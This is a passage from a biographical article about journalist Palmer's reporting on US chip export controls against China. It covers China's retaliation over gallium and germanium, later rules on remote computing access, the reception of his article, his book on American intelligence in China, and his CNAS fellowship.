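Retaliation was a more immediate risk. China's first response was muted: it complained of "technological hegemony" and took a case to the World Trade Organization. This seemed to confirm the American view that it had a weak hand. Then its regulators restricted purchases from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and on 1 August 2023 it began controlling exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. By Palmer's estimate, China produced about 90 per cent of the world's gallium and 60 per cent of its germanium. (He called them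 rare earths, which they are not, although China dominates that industry as well.)

Palmer described the move as a warning shot and said that China would also hurt itself if it restricted sales of the metals too much, because it needed the income. American chip companies faced the same problem, since China was one of their largest markets. Each government was looking for a measure that would hurt the other side more than its own.

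The controls have since expanded to cover computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

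### Who read the article, and how

*The New York Times* released the article under the shorter title "The Silicon Blockade" as an episode of *The Sunday Read*, a podcast series of narrated magazine features.

CSET and CNAS both posted notices directing readers to the article. CSET's notice quoted Wolf, and CNAS's included an extract from Palmer's article that quoted Kilcrease. Think tanks routinely publicise their experts' press appearances, so the notices show that the article was useful to the people in it but are not independent reviews of its argument.

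Two very different publications took Palmer's article as evidence that the controls were meant to hurt Chinese industry broadly. investingLive's *US microchip curbs on China aim to halt Chinese innovation* (2023), a short notice for financial traders, called the article eye-opening and its title "not overstated". It concluded that damage to a wide range of Chinese industries was probably the aim as well as the result. Beams, who summarized the article for the World Socialist Web Site, which speaks for a Trotskyist movement, thought Palmer had exposed the Biden administration's lies. He contrasted the article with Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's claim that the controls were narrow and not aimed at the wider economy. He took Kilcrease's remark as proof that the whole Chinese economy was the target, and predicted that the conflict over technology would become a military one.

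Beams had some support for the first part of this. Allen said openly that the target was China's AI industry, which is much larger than its military, and Palmer's language about eradication encouraged a broad reading. But Kilcrease spoke of key technologies, not the whole economy. Palmer also did not accuse officials of the deliberate deception that Beams saw. On the podcast he described an administration that believed in its security case and preferred not to dwell on the economic effects, which is closer to spin than to lying.

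Palmer spent most of the podcast interview on how the controls worked and what China might do next, and did not explain there what had drawn him to the subject. His articles moved from a scientist to an app to the chips behind both, much as Washington's attention did in those years, so their order may not reflect a plan. An editor looking for the next big China story could have chosen the same subjects. His training in security studies would have helped him with the article on chips.

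### The book and the fellowships

The chip article is the latest long feature that can be firmly attributed to Palmer. He remains a contributing writer at *The New York Times Magazine*, and a book may account for much of the gap since then.

ASU mentions the book on American intelligence in China in a single phrase, without giving its title, publisher, publication date or the period it covers. It could cover any period from the Second World War, when American intelligence officers worked in China, to the present, when the country is one of their main targets. Reliable sources are also harder to find for this subject than for most of his magazine work. When he wrote about Lieber and the October 7 controls, he could begin from a criminal charge or a published rule, but governments keep intelligence records secret for decades, and people who took part often cannot speak freely or have reasons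 to embellish.

In 2025 Palmer was an ASU Future Security Fellow at New America. ASU now lists him as a former fellow. Its profile mentions the book and the fellowship together, which suggests the book was his project there.

CNAS announced him as a member of its 2026 class of NextGen National Security Fellows on 28 January 2026. Most of the people listed near him in CNAS (2026) work in government or the armed forces, including a US intelligence officer, an Army captain, a Marine Corps major and a military adviser in the Senate. CNAS also says he is a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research and membership organisation in New York, but does not say when his term began. Term membership is the council's fixed-length category for younger professionals.

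The NextGen fellowship connects Palmer to CNAS, whose staff he has used as sources. He quoted Kilcrease of CNAS in July 2023, two and a half years before it named him a fellow, and nothing suggests that the quotation led to the fellowship. But if he quotes its experts on China again, readers could reasonably expect him to mention the fellowship.
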